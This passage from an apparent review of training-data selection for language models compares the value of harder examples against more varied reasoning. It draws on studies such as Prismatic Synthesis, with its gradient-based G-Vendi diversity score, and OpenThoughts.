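These two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because neither found a reliable benefit in choosing only the most difficult examples. Shin and colleagues' gain came from a broader selection that also included questions the model could solve up to half the time.

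### Different stories or different reasoning?

"Diversity" can mean variety in subjects, wording or ways of solving a problem. Jung, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Prismatic Synthesis*, tested which of these helps a student with unfamiliar mathematics problems. They generated two datasets with the same model:

- One started from 10,000 different problems but only 100 personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that give a problem its setting.
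- The other started from only 100 problems but 10,000 personas.

The first dataset had more kinds of reasoning, and the second, which used varied personas, had more topics and phrasings. Jung and colleagues trained small student models on 10,000 examples from each. On new kinds of problems, the student trained on varied reasoning reached 55 per cent of the accuracy of a model trained on their full pool of 1.5 million examples, and the student trained on varied personas reached 38 per cent. With 50,000 examples, the figures were 63 and 42 per cent.

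In-breadth rewriting can make a dataset look more varied while the student still practises the same calculation, as when a percentage problem is moved from a shop to a farm. An ordinary comparison of embeddings doesn't detect this, and the dataset with varied personas scored higher for diversity on that measure.

Jung and colleagues therefore measure diversity with gradients, which show how training on each example would change a model:

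G-Vendi = exp(−Σ λ_i log λ_i)

Here λ_i is the share of the gradients' variation that lies in direction i. The score is 1 if every example would change the model in the same direction, and 50 if the variation is spread equally over 50 directions. Across datasets of 100,000 examples, this score correlated at 0.90 with performance on unfamiliar mathematics tests, compared with 0.75 for a similar score based on embeddings. Some varied sets of 10,000 examples trained better students than less varied sets of 100,000.

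The experiments controlled for the amount of data and how the model generated it, but the sets may still have differed in difficulty. A set with many kinds of reasoning may also include more hard problems.

### When does each matter more?

Making instructions harder helps most when the student model already finds the seed instructions easy. This fits the large gain from WizardCoder's first round and the poor results of Shin and colleagues' easy examples. As the data gets harder, easier examples become more valuable. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes an unusually well-controlled test of this in reinforcement learning. One dataset had problems at difficulty levels 10, 13, 17 and 20, and the other at levels 17, 18, 19 and 20, with the same share of problems at level 20 and the same training budget. The model trained on the first dataset did substantially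 better on the hardest problems.

A developer with a large pool of training examples can select only the hardest and still cover many topics. In a small pool, each filter removes more of the variety. Jin, Yang and colleagues (*Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, 2026) chose 1,000 medical questions from a pool of about 23,000. They removed parts of their selection method one after another and found that sampling for diversity had added 1.24 points and filtering out easy questions had added 0.93. Two other steps that favoured difficult examples had together added 1.43 points. The pool already excluded questions that two Qwen models could answer, so difficulty still mattered after a first round of filtering. But the size of each effect may depend on the order of removal.

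*OpenMMReasoner* (2025) reports that filtering a set of 583,000 examples by difficulty or length made the student model worse, and attributes this to less varied answers. Filtering also left fewer examples, which could have had the same effect.

Diversity should matter more for a general assistant than for a model that only has to solve one type of problem. Jung and colleagues found that when the test problems resembled the training problems, diversity was less strongly connected to performance and the amount of data mattered more. For narrow tasks, a good source of questions may be more useful than a mixture of many. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments on data for mathematics, code and science, and found that questions from the best one or two sources trained better student models than a mixture of 8 or 16. This does not show that variety itself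 is harmful, because adding a weak source raises diversity but also lowers quality. In the same experiments, selecting questions that a model rated as difficult, or that got long answers, worked better than filters based on embeddings.

**Base model.** Shin and colleagues found that questions chosen because they were hard for Qwen also helped two of three other models, but not Gemma3-4B. A strong base model may need neither harder nor more varied questions to learn a new way of answering. In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), 10 problems with five solutions each worked about as well as 50 problems with one solution each. Fifty examples are too few to teach much mathematics, so the training probably brought out reasoning the model could already do. The paper credits good demonstrations of reasoning, which come from whoever writes the answers.
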